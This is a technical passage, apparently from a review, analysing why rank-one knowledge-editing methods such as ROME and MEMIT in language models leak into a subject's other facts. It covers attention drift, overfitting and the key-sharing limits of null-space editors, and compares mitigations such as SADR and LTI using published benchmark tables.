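At the subject's own key the gain is 1, so W₂k = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) = v₂. The first value has gone. It has also gone everywhere else, as substituting the first edit, W₁x = Wx + g(x)(v₁ − Wk), shows:

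W₂x = Wx + g(x)(v₂ − Wk)

This is exactly the matrix that a single edit with v₂ would have produced. If the keys differ slightly, a little of the first value remains. For example, when the first key has a gain of 0.95 under the second edit, the matrix maps it to roughly 5% of v₁ plus 95% of v₂.

The model can still recall the first fact if v₂ happens to support it. ROME finds v₂ by running a model that already contains the first edit. If the search starts from the layer's current output, v₁, and doesn't move far, v₂ may keep some of what made the model recall the first fact. But ROME's objective has no term for preserving that fact.

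MEMIT can insert both facts at once, but neither gets the value that MEMIT computed for it. The method solves for the matrix with the smallest total squared error, and the best compromise between two targets at one key is their average, (v₁ + v₂)/2.

CounterFact is a poor dataset for testing whether editing one fact about a subject changes its other facts, because it averages only 1.1 records per subject and never has more than four. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces S²RKE, a dataset built from YAGO, a database that draws on Wikipedia and other sources. S²RKE has 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, with 43 relations and 3 to 13 records per subject.

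In a pilot experiment, Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to make the same number of edits to GPT-J in three ways, with one, two or three edits per subject. The more edits each subject received, the less often the edits worked, both on the original prompts and on paraphrases. This problem would not have shown up in the score on neighbourhood prompts or in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text), because neither changed.

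They then tried six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7b, repeating each test 30 times with different edits. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. Fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons showed little difference. These three editors were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall. But the result also fits the derivation, since none of the three writes its edits at a key computed from the subject's name.

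Two more experiments support the explanation. In one, Duan and colleagues made a series of edits and varied whether the last edit had the same subject as the first. The first edit scored much lower when the subjects matched, so the loss came from later edits interfering with earlier ones. In the other, they made two edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and compared the keys. When both facts were about the same subject, the keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects were different.

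Duan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a basketball player called James. One edit changes his team from the Lakers to the Warriors, and a second changes his citizenship from the USA to England. The model then gives his country as England but his team as Phoenix, which is neither the old answer nor the new one. One would expect this if the value from the second edit had replaced the value from the first, because the second value was not optimised for questions about his team.

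A ROME edit can disrupt a subject's original facts in much the same way that a second edit to the subject disrupts the first. Those facts relied on the matrix's original output at the subject's name, which ROME replaces with a value chosen for one relation. They may be somewhat safer than an inserted fact, which depends on a single matrix, because other layers also contribute to them. Restoring them with more ROME edits is unlikely to work, because each repair would overwrite the previous edit.

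### Which subjects and facts suffer most?

Real-world facts depend on each other in ways that are hard to list, so it is difficult to say why an edit damages some and not others. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small models on invented facts. They generated random networks of 200 entities and 50 relations and wrote each fact as three tokens: a subject, a relation and an object. The relations are arbitrary, so no fact follows from another and any change outside the edited fact is unwanted.

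Takahashi and colleagues used two kinds of network. In an Erdős–Rényi network, every pair of entities is equally likely to be connected, so all entities have similar numbers of facts. In a Barabási–Albert network, a few entities have very many facts and most have few, which is closer to the real world. Models with the GPT-2 architecture and 6, 12 or 24 layers learned about 99% of the facts. The researchers then edited these models with ROME.

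The table gives three percentages for each model. The second column shows the percentage of facts about the edited subject for which the model still gave its old answer. The third shows the percentage for which the old object was at least more probable than the edited one.

| Network and layers | Same subject, answer unchanged | Same subject, old object beats edited object | Same relation, answer unchanged |
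|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 6 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 100.0 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 12 | 39.6 | 89.8 | 99.8 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 24 | 35.9 | 84.0 | 99.1 |
| Barabási–Albert, 6 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 99.9 |
| Barabási–Albert, 12 | 24.8 | 82.3 | 99.9 |
| Barabási–Albert, 24 | 16.5 | 48.9 | 99.8 |

ROME barely changed facts about other subjects, but it changed many or most of the facts about the edited subject. The subject always comes before the relation in these texts, and the causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the subject's key is identical for every relation.

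The table also shows that comparing only two objects can miss many wrong answers. In the 12-layer model trained on the Barabási–Albert network, the old object ranked above the edited one on 82.3% of the same-subject facts, but the model still gave the old answer on only 24.8%. So on at least 57% of these facts, the model gave a wrong answer but would have passed a test like R-Specificity. These wrong answers are comparable to "Shanghai Shenhua", though their share may be quite different in a full-sized model.

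Takahashi and colleagues also measured how strongly the update responded to each key. In all six models, the response was larger for facts about the edited subject than for facts with the same relation, but in the last model the averages were fairly close, at 5.9 and 4.7. ROME changed 83% of the same-subject facts and almost none of the same-relation facts, so the size of the update can't be the only cause.

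Editing subjects with many facts reduced overall accuracy the most. In the Barabási–Albert models, the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the overall loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. In the Erdős–Rényi models, where subjects differ less in their number of connections, it was between 0.26 and 0.33.

This correlation may come partly from how the loss is measured. The loss seems to be counted over all the facts in the network, so if an edit ruins half of the facts about its subject, editing a subject with 40 facts will cause ten times the damage of editing one with 4, even if each fact is equally fragile. The RippleEdits results avoid this problem because they give the share of facts lost for each edit, and they still suggest that popular subjects are more fragile in LLaMA and GPT-2 XL. The popular subjects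 have an average of 115 facts in Wikidata, compared with 13 for the random ones.

Edits that moved the subject's internal representation further tended to do more damage. The correlation was around 0.3 in the Erdős–Rényi models. It was 0.64 and 0.71 in two of the Barabási–Albert models but disappeared in the third, which had 24 layers.

Takahashi and colleagues then looked for differences between the facts about a subject that changed and those that didn't. They report three:

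- **Similar relations.** The relations of the facts that changed were more similar to the edited relation in all six models. In the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model, the average similarity was 0.59 for facts that changed and 0.49 for facts that didn't.
- **Crowded objects.** The model's representations of the objects tended to lie closer to those of other objects, where a small shift could produce a different answer. The differences were often tiny (0.624 against 0.622 in one model), and in the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model they went the other way.
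- **Distorted representations.** The final hidden state moved further for a given change at the subject. This held in all six models, but it is almost a restatement of the damage, because a fact whose final state moves further is more likely to get a new answer.

Similarity between relations is the only factor that held in every model and can be measured before the edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes related proposals from other researchers that facts with similar embeddings are more exposed to harmful side effects, and that similar gradients indicate where an edit will spread usefully. If both are right, similarity alone can't distinguish leakage from the changes an edit should cause.

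Zhang and colleagues built FINE-KED, a benchmark of natural facts, to evaluate an editor that tries to separate the part of a subject's representation that concerns the edited fact from the rest. The benchmark tests facts that share the edited subject but have a different relation and object. For example, if an edit changes the president of the USA, the model should still give Washington as the capital. The facts are grouped into three levels by how similar their relation is to the edited one.

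A fact can depend on the edit even when its relation and object both differ from the edited ones, though Zhang and colleagues call these facts logically independent on the basis of those differences. For example, Messi's country of residence has a different relation and object from his club, but Cohen and colleagues expect it to change when he moves to Inter Miami. Leakage is probably hardest to distinguish from proper consequences of the edit at the level with the most similar relations, where both should be most common.

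## How does the edit reach an unrelated answer inside the network?

When ROME edits a model to say that the Louvre is in Rome, it changes the vector at "Louvre". If a prompt mentions the Louvre and then asks about Obama, the model answers from its state at the last token, so attention must carry the edit there. In GPT-J, the edit leaks largely because the last token attends more to the edited name than it did before the edit. When researchers restored the original attention in ten layers, the probability of the edited object, such as "Rome", fell by more than half.

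### How a model normally recalls a fact

An unedited model seems to collect many facts about a subject before it selects the one that the question calls for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this with about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. They describe three steps:

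1. Early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the state at the last subject token.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject's state and adds it at the last token.

The subject's state can be converted into a ranking of the vocabulary, the same way the model converts its final state into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the token this state belongs to reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

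To study the other two steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to chosen words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. So the last token receives the relation first, then the information from the subject.

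On 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added to the last token a vector whose top word was the model's answer. At least one MLP layer did so on 31.3%. Just before attention extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention doesn't simply copy the most prominent word there.

Some of the knowledge is in the attention weights, which ROME doesn't change. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) already linked the subject's name to the answer.

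Reading a hidden state as a list of words is approximate, especially in early layers. Nearly a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention. The pathway may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more in Qwen-based models.

### Two ways to deliver the wrong answer

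If recall works like this, putting "Rome" among the Louvre's attributes shouldn't affect a question about Obama, because the model would extract "Rome" only when the question is about the Louvre's location. If "Rome" appears in other answers, the edit must also change what attention extracts.

Consider a single attention head. It assigns each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If α is its weight on "Louvre" and u is the vector it would deliver from there at full weight, "Louvre" contributes αu to the last token. After the edit, the contribution is α′u′, and the change is

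α′u′ − αu = α(u′ − u) + (α′ − α)u′

The first term is a change in content, which occurs even if the head attends to "Louvre" as before. The second is a change in attention, through which the head passes on more of what the state at "Louvre" now contains.

A shift in attention also suppresses the right answer, because any extra weight on one token comes from the others. Suppose a head gives "Louvre" a weight of 0.10 and "Obama" 0.60. The head computes these weights from raw scores, which depend on the tokens' states, so an edit at "Louvre" can raise that token's score. If the score rises by 2, the weight on "Louvre" grows to 0.45 and the weight on "Obama" falls to 0.37, although the edit hasn't changed the model's stored information about Obama.

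### Copying edited states into the original model

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* reports three experiments that trace how ROME edits to layer 5 of GPT-J reach unrelated answers. They use distracting-neighbour prompts and prompts about the edited subject's other relations, both from the paper's leakage tests.

In the substitution experiment, the researchers ran the edited model on a distracting-neighbour prompt and recorded the output of every module. They then ran the original model on the same prompt, but replaced the outputs of one kind of module in six adjacent layers with those recorded from the edited model. They measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

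| States copied from the edited model | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 4.59 |
| Attention outputs | 3.74 |
| The whole edit, for comparison | 5.26 |

The MLP outputs did the most damage near the edited layer, as expected, and the attention outputs did the most at the last token in the middle and upper layers. The two falls add up to more than 5.26, so they can't be separate shares of the damage. They are better seen as two stages of one route, since the MLP writes the altered vector at the subject and attention later moves it to the last token.

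The same layers and tokens that lowered the probability of the right answer also raised the probability of the edited object, which suggests that a single flow of information causes both changes.

Substituting an edited state into an otherwise unedited model can show that the state is enough to cause damage. For attention, this result is almost inevitable, because only attention can carry the edit's effect from the subject to the last token. The edit also slightly affects other tokens directly, because their edit gain is small but rarely exactly zero. The copied attention output combines both terms of the equation above, so the experiment can't show whether the heads attended more to the subject or just found different content there.

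### Does extra attention go with wrong answers?

In the correlation experiment, the researchers directly measured how the edit changed each prompt's attention weights at the last token, in the layers where attention had mattered most. They then correlated several measures of this change, which they call attention drift, with the edited object's probability.

| Measure of attention drift | Distracting neighbours | Other relations |
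|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, summed over all heads | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Largest change in any head, at the last subject token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Largest change in any head, at the other tokens | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Total change over all heads, at the last subject token | 0.43 | 0.50 |

(The printed formulas subtract the new weight from the old one, which would measure a fall in attention, but the paper's discussion makes clear that it means a rise.)

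The researchers conclude that the main trigger is a few heads attending far too much to the last subject token. The last three rows support this, though the gaps are modest. The first row fits less well because, on the relation prompts, overall drift predicted the edited object's probability better than the largest change at the subject did. A correlation of 0.55 also leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

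Even a much higher correlation wouldn't establish the cause. An edit with a stronger value vector might both attract more attention and deliver more of "Rome", so the extra attention could be a by-product. Delivering "Rome" could also cause the extra attention, because attention weights depend on the state at the last token. Once one layer has delivered "Rome" there, heads in later layers may attend more to the Louvre.

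The researchers checked whether the size of the edit could explain the pattern. On distracting-neighbour prompts, the distance between the subject's old and new hidden states was almost uncorrelated with the edited object's probability (0.01). On relation prompts the correlation was 0.31, half that of the overall attention drift. This makes the size of the edit an unlikely common cause, at least for distracting neighbours, but the direction of the change could still matter. Cosine similarity between the old and new states can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how far the new state points towards "Rome".

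### Restoring the original attention

To test the cause, the researchers ran a patching experiment. They stored the original model's attention weights for each prompt, then ran the edited model with those weights in ten consecutive layers. The edited vector was still present at the subject, but the heads in those layers attended to it only as much as they had before the edit.

| Relative change after patching | Distracting neighbours | Other relations |
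|---|---|---|
| Edited object's probability | −54.0% | −89.6% |
| Right answer's probability | +28.6% | +739.2% |

The paper reports these figures as two pairs without naming the tasks, but the averages from its leakage tests make it possible to match each figure to its task. The edited model gave the right answer an average probability of 10.5% on distracting-neighbour prompts. A 28.6% rise gives 13.4%, close to the unedited model's 13.8%, while a 739.2% rise would give an implausible 88%.

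The 739.2% increase is also hard to interpret. An increase of that size from the relation prompts' average of 3.3% would give about 28%, more than three times the unedited model's 8.8%. The patching experiment may have used prompts with a lower starting probability, or restoring the weights may have done more than undo the damage. The 89.6% fall in the edited object's probability is easier to interpret because that probability started high.

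A narrower version of the experiment restored only one number per head, the raw score that determines how much the last token attends to the last subject token. In the middle and upper layers, this changed the probabilities by almost as much as restoring all the attention weights. So most of the effect seems to depend on the last token attending directly to the subject, rather than on information passing through the words in between.

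Patching shows that much of the leakage depends on the changed attention, which substitution and correlation could not show. It also suggests that the edit hides the subject's other facts more than it erases them, since patching made the right answers more probable with the edited vector still in place. But the changed attention can't be the original source of "Rome", because heads that attended more to an unedited Louvre vector would retrieve Paris.

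Some leakage remained. If the percentages apply to the averages from the main tests, the edited object's probability fell from 24.9% to about 11% on distracting-neighbour prompts and from 48.4% to about 5% on the others. This remaining leakage could come from changed content or from attention in layers outside the patch.

### Where the relation takes effect

A second explanation for the leakage focuses on the words that ROME's key leaves out. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues repeated the tracing experiment behind ROME on 1,000 facts, but added noise to the relation ("is a citizen of") instead of the subject. The table shows how many percentage points of the right answer's probability were recovered, averaged over all layers.

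| Restored position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |
| Any other position | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues also examined which words rank highest in the hidden state at the last relation token. Among the top 50, the share that were possible answers for the relation, such as names of countries after "is a citizen of", rose from the first layer of GPT-2 XL to about the 36th of its 48. Switching off MLPs at that token reduced this share much more than switching off attention did. They conclude that the model builds up candidate answers at that token and picks the answer from among them.

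ROME writes its edit at the subject in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, well before this process finishes. Liu and colleagues attribute the leakage to this mismatch, because an edit made at that point can't depend on a relation the model hasn't yet computed. Their editor writes at the last relation token instead.

The tracing result is weaker evidence than the large ratios suggest, because the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model has to form its answer whatever the relation is. Restoring an output there could help by supplying part of the answer, even if the model processed the relation elsewhere. Prompts with a few neutral words after the relation would separate the two positions.

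The low values at the subject are also partly inevitable. When the whole relation follows the name, noise in the relation can't alter the state at the name, so restoring that state changes nothing. These prompts add zeros to the average, so it is weak evidence about prompts where the relation comes first. In Llama-2-7b, the last relation token still had the largest effect, but that effect was only 0.06 points.

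A more basic objection applies to timing as a full explanation. If Geva and colleagues are right, an unedited model also builds up the Louvre's state before it has processed the question, and it can still answer questions about the architect and the opening date. A fact can therefore be written early, at the subject, without making other answers wrong. Something about the vector that ROME writes must make later layers treat it differently from an ordinary attribute.

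### Training the value until it always wins

The overfitting account attributes that difference to how ROME finds v*. Every example that rewards "Rome" contains both the Louvre and the edited relation. A vector can therefore satisfy these examples by producing "Rome" only for questions about location, or by producing it after any mention of the Louvre. Only the loss term that limits essence drift discourages the second solution.

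Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested for this with a benchmark called EVOKE. One of its edits changes the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs. They then ask the edited model questions whose answers have nothing to do with Jobs, such as "When was Microsoft founded?" or "Who is the founder of Amazon?" The table gives the average probability (%) that GPT-J assigns to the edited object.

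| Editor | Same subject, other relation | Same relation, other subject | Edited statement, then a question about another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| ROME | 54.2 | 2.5 | 26.1 |
| MEMIT | 33.5 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| Fine-tuning, no limit | 37.5 | 56.5 | 77.4 |
| FT-L | 0.9 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| MEND | 12.1 | 13.3 | 36.3 |

After ROME's edits, the model assigned the edited object more than half of the probability on questions about the same subject, up from almost none before editing. The right answer was more probable than the edited object on only 6.8% of these questions, a smaller share than in either of the earlier studies of GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT mostly linked the subject to the edited object, while unlimited fine-tuning and MEND also linked the relation to it.

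Some of the wrong answers are the wrong kind of thing. On questions such as "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?", ROME raised the edited object's average probability from 0.3% to 41.0%, even though the object is a person and can't be the answer.

Overfitting would explain these results, but the attention and relation accounts predict them too. Better evidence comes from changing the training examples while keeping the rest of the editor the same. Zhang and colleagues gave MEMIT extra examples about the same subject with other relations, such as Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, which improved its scores on all their leakage tests. Extra paraphrases of the edited fact made those scores worse, probably because they pushed the edit further toward producing "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft came up. Inserting many facts at once made little difference, since each fact still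 had only a few examples.

*Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (Liu et al., 2025) finds that editing overfits different tokens of the new knowledge at different rates. When the new object has several tokens, training may therefore overfit one token while it is still raising the probability of another.

### Does training create the extra attention?

An experiment in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* connects overfitting with attention. ROME's gradient descent can make "Rome" more probable in two ways, by changing the information that attention heads take from the subject or by making the heads attend to the subject more. To block the second, the researchers made 100 edits to GPT-2 XL in which the search for v* ignored any benefit from changing the attention weights.

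In about half the cases, the edited object still reached a probability above 95%, and the researchers call these edits easy. In the rest, the probability was lower, often much lower. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model passed each test.

| Edits | Training of v* | Editing prompt | Paraphrases | Distracting neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No edit | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
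| | Ordinary ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | Attention route blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard | No edit | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| | Ordinary ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| | Attention route blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

Blocking the route more than doubled the score on distracting neighbours in both groups. For the easy edits, this cost nothing on the editing prompt and 9 points on paraphrases. Ordinary ROME had therefore made these edits leak more than their success on the editing prompt required. (Their perfect score there is partly a matter of selection, because the researchers defined the easy edits by how well they worked with the route blocked.)

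The hard edits seem to need the extra attention to the subject. Under ordinary ROME, the harder an edit was to make without it, the more attention drift the edit caused, with a correlation of 0.75. The researchers interpret this as training taking a shortcut when a new fact is hard to insert, by making the subject's state so prominent to the attention heads that the model outputs the fact anyway. This would explain why the model can answer "Rome" even to a question about Obama, but the experiment covers only 100 edits in one model.

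Neither group recovered the unedited model's score. The researchers had only stopped the search from optimizing for changes to the attention weights. The finished edit could still change those weights, so some of the remaining leakage may also come from attention.

### Do the three accounts compete?

The three accounts mostly describe different parts of one process. An edit at the subject can't depend on a question that comes later, as Liu and colleagues stress. Training on a single relation does almost nothing to limit the new object to that relation, and it often produces a vector that receives extra attention. All three imply that the problem starts at the subject's name and that the model gives too little weight to the rest of the prompt.

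They differ on which factor is decisive. The position of the edit does not fully explain the leakage, because edits at the same token and layer leak by different amounts depending on how v* was trained. Blocking the attention route during that training raised the distracting-neighbour score from 16.0% to 40.3% for the same easy edits. Position probably makes leakage possible, while the training of v* largely determines how much occurs.

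How much of the leakage comes from attention and how much from content is less clear. A full test would combine the two versions of each:

| | Original state at the subject | Edited state at the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention weights | Unedited model | Patching experiment |
| Edited attention weights | Not reported | Edited model |

In the missing case, the original model would attend to the unedited Louvre as strongly as the edited model attends to the edited one. If extra attention is harmful by itself, the right answer about Obama should become less probable, but "Rome" should become only slightly more probable. Comparing all four cases on the same prompts would show how much of the damage depends on both changes.

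The kind of wrong answer also helps distinguish the accounts. After ROME edited Messi's native language to Chinese, the model output a Chinese football club as his team. That answer fits the relation, so the model had evidently processed the question and combined it with altered information about Messi. A vector that forces the model to output the edited object should instead produce answers like "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York".

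Answers of this second kind may be common. In one of Takahashi and colleagues' small models, most of the wrong answers about the edited subject weren't the edited object. Overfitting to the edited object doesn't easily explain those errors. EVOKE and the attention experiments track only the right answer and the edited object, so they would largely miss them. To test whether extra attention causes both kinds of error or mainly the first, researchers could count how many of an edited model's wrong answers fit the relation and how many don't, then count again with the original attention restored.

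## What reduces the leakage, and what does it cost?

Several repairs make a rank-one edit leak less, some by changing the vector that the edit writes at the subject's name and others by making the edit depend on the relation. In GPT-J, none of them restores the subject's other facts to their state before the edit, and all of them work less well than ROME on paraphrases. Most editing methods instead protect existing keys to limit side effects, but this can't help when two relations share a key.

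### Why protecting more keys can't separate two relations

ROME requires the new matrix to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\*. Suppose someone also adds the fact about the Louvre's architect to the pairs that the edit must preserve. In "The Louvre was designed by", the key at "Louvre" is k\* again, so the extra requirement is Ŵk\* = Wk\*. Both equations can hold only if v\* = Wk\*, so the edit changes nothing. A better estimate of C or a different formula for Ŵ can't resolve this conflict, because a matrix returns only one vector for each key.

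Making the protection a preference instead of a strict requirement doesn't help either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the aim of most such editors as one sum, with a weight λ₁ on errors in the new facts and λ₂ on errors in the preserved ones. ROME is the limit where λ₁ grows without bound. If a new fact and a preserved fact both have the key k\*, and no other key matters, the sum is smallest when

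Ŵk\* = (λ₁v\* + λ₂Wk\*) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

With equal weights, the subject receives half of the edit whether the question is about the Louvre's location or its architect. The edit is therefore weaker but no more selective.

When the relation comes before the name, the two keys can differ, but if they are similar, changing the output for one while protecting the other requires a much larger update. Suppose two keys of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The update can use only the part of the first key that is perpendicular to the second, which has length √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. It must therefore be about 2.3 times as large as an update that only inserts the fact, or about 5 times as large at a similarity of 0.98. It would also depend on the small part of the key that varies with the wording, so a paraphrase might no longer trigger the edit.

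### Do null-space editors avoid the problem?

*AlphaEdit* (2024) goes furthest in protecting existing keys. It takes a sample of keys to preserve and finds their null space, the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. It then restricts the update to those directions, so the new matrix returns the old output for every key in the sample. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that this holds however large the update is, but that the method computes the null space only once, from a fixed sample.

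This doesn't separate relations that share a key. If the sample contains the Louvre's key, the restricted update can't change the output there, and the edit fails. Otherwise, the edit can change the output, but only for every relation that shares the key at once. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the projection can weaken the edit when the Louvre's key partly overlaps the protected ones. It weakens the edit equally for the location and the architect.

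The main results in *AlphaEdit* cover efficacy, generalisation, specificity, fluency and consistency on CounterFact, but not whether the subject's other facts are preserved. (*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), which edits by steering a model's activations, does test relation specificity on RippleEdits.) Zhang and colleagues filled this gap with FINE-KED, their benchmark of facts that share the edited subject. The table gives the average preservation score as a percentage.

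| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
| ROME | 49.5 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| ROME with extra facts | 50.8 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| MEMIT with extra facts | 49.8 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| DiKE | 55.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

AlphaEdit did slightly worse than MEMIT in two models and 4 points better in the third. Its extra protection therefore did little to preserve the subject's other facts, as expected from the argument.

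The versions "with extra facts" add several of the subject's other facts to each edit as constraints. They gained 5 to 11 points in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B but almost nothing in GPT-2 XL. These gains are consistent with the argument. FINE-KED uses prompts such as "The place of death of X is", which put the relation before the subject, so the keys can differ a little. Extra facts can also change which vector the edit writes, even when they can't give each relation its own vector.

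The drawback is that someone has to supply the extra facts for every edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* describes a way to construct them. For an edit to the president of the USA, the procedure extracts the country's capital, currency, language and continent and treats them as constraints. It can protect only the relations it finds.

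### Can one vector serve several relations?

If the matrix must return a single vector for "Louvre", then to avoid leakage that vector has to produce "Rome" after "is located in" and the old answers after any other prompt about it. One vector could do this, since the original already supports many facts at once and MEMIT-Merge finds a single vector for several new facts about one subject.

However, such a vector is more fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that a vector for several edits tolerated average noise of only 23.3 before the model stopped giving the new answers. This is about a quarter of the limit for a single edit, and less than the shift caused by rewording a prompt. They measured this for inserted facts, but a vector that also had to preserve old facts would probably lose some tolerance too, which would explain why repairs of this kind tend to do worse on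 paraphrases.

### Penalising extra attention to the subject

An edit leaks partly because attention heads concentrate on the edited name. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* therefore proposes Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which discourages this while ROME searches for v\*. It adds a term to ROME's loss:

v\* = the z that minimises L(z) + γ L_SADR(z)

L(z) is the original loss, and γ controls the strength of the penalty. For each of ROME's random prefixes, the penalty is

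Σ_l Σ_{h in H_l} KL(A_{l,h} ‖ A_{l,h}(z))

and L_SADR is the average over prefixes. A_{l,h} is the set of weights with which the last token attends to the text in head h of layer l of the original model, and A_{l,h}(z) is the same set after the edit inserts z. H_l contains only the heads that pay too much attention to the last subject token, s:

H_l = {h : A_{l,h}(z)[s] > M_l}

The limit, M_l, is the largest weight that any head in that layer gave to s in the original model.

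Suppose that a layer has three heads, with original weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 on "Louvre", and that a candidate vector changes them to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.28. The limit is 0.30, so the penalty applies only to the head at 0.45. The head whose weight grew from 0.05 to 0.25 escapes, although its attention to the subject increased fivefold. If the penalised head's other weights shrink in proportion, its penalty is

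0.10 ln(0.10/0.45) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.55) ≈ 0.29

The rule lets some heads attend more to the subject, which may be necessary for an edit to work. When the researchers penalised every head in GPT-J, the edits were less successful and less specific at every value of γ they tried.

The table gives scores for ROME with and without SADR, as percentages.

| Model | Editor | Other relations | Distracting neighbours | Paraphrases |
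|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 79.7 | 62.0 | 17.7 |
| | ROME | 11.9 | 30.4 | 99.6 |
| | ROME with SADR | 27.8 | 49.4 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 92.7 | 64.3 | 9.5 |
| | ROME | 29.4 | 52.2 | 99.5 |
| | ROME with SADR | 47.7 | 58.5 | 96.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | None | 83.8 | 58.3 | 17.6 |
| | ROME | 15.1 | 8.8 | 98.8 |
| | ROME with SADR | 34.9 | 35.0 | 96.1 |

SADR recovered 52% to 60% of the points that ROME lost on distracting neighbours, but only 23% to 29% of those lost on the subject's other relations. The gains the paper highlights, up to 130.9% and 295.8%, are relative improvements in GPT-NeoX-20B, where ROME alone scored very low.

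With SADR, paraphrase scores fell by about 3 points. The paper describes the drop as less than 3%, but in GPT-J the score fell by 3.2 points with ROME and 3.6 with PMET. SADR also raised the relation scores of MEMIT and PMET by 6 to 18 points. It improved the distracting-neighbour scores much less with these two editors in GPT-NeoX-20B, where they remained at 18.5% for MEMIT and 11.6% for PMET.

In GPT-J, SADR preserved more of the other facts at a given level of edit success than changing ROME's number of optimisation steps, its learning rate or the weight of its essence-drift term did. The comparison matters because a weaker edit would also leak less, which could have explained SADR's gains.

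SADR probably recovers so little on other relations because it calculates the penalty only on the editing prompt. A vector can keep attention within the limit after "is located in" and still attract too much after "was designed by", a prompt the search doesn't use. The patching experiment, which removed most of the leakage on relation prompts, restored the original attention on the test prompts themselves.

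### Copying the effect of a fact in the prompt

ROME's loss keeps falling as the probability of "Rome" approaches 1, so the search can make the new fact much stronger than an ordinary one. In their work on overfitting, Zhang and colleagues propose Learn the Inference (LTI), which gives the search a more moderate target. They run the unedited model on a prompt that states the new fact and then starts the same sentence again, such as "The Louvre is located in Rome. The Louvre is located in". The edited model should behave the same way without the added statement.

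The loss has three parts:

L = λL_SRC + βL_ODC + αL_N

Minimizing L_N raises the probability of the edited object, as in ROME. L_ODC is the KL divergence between the edited model's prediction and the unedited model's prediction when the new fact is in its prompt. L_SRC similarly compares the two models' representations of the subject in a layer above the edited one. Removing L_ODC left ROME with LTI about as leaky as ordinary ROME, while removing L_SRC did less harm.

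The table gives the share of questions on which the right answer scored higher than the edited object, and the share of paraphrases on which the edit worked.

| Model | Editor | Same subject, other relation | Edited statement, then a question about another subject | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 85.6 | 54.6 | 22.8 |
| | ROME | 21.8 | 15.2 | 96.3 |
| | ROME with LTI | 30.8 | 28.2 | 92.1 |
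| GPT-J | None | 80.4 | 64.8 | 15.5 |
| | ROME | 6.8 | 32.6 | 99.3 |
| | ROME with LTI | 28.4 | 49.7 | 96.3 |

In GPT-J, LTI recovered 53% of the loss on questions that followed the edited statement and 29% on the subject's other facts. SADR recovered 60% and 23%, respectively. The two methods constrain different things, but they have similar benefits and reduce performance on paraphrases by about the same amount.

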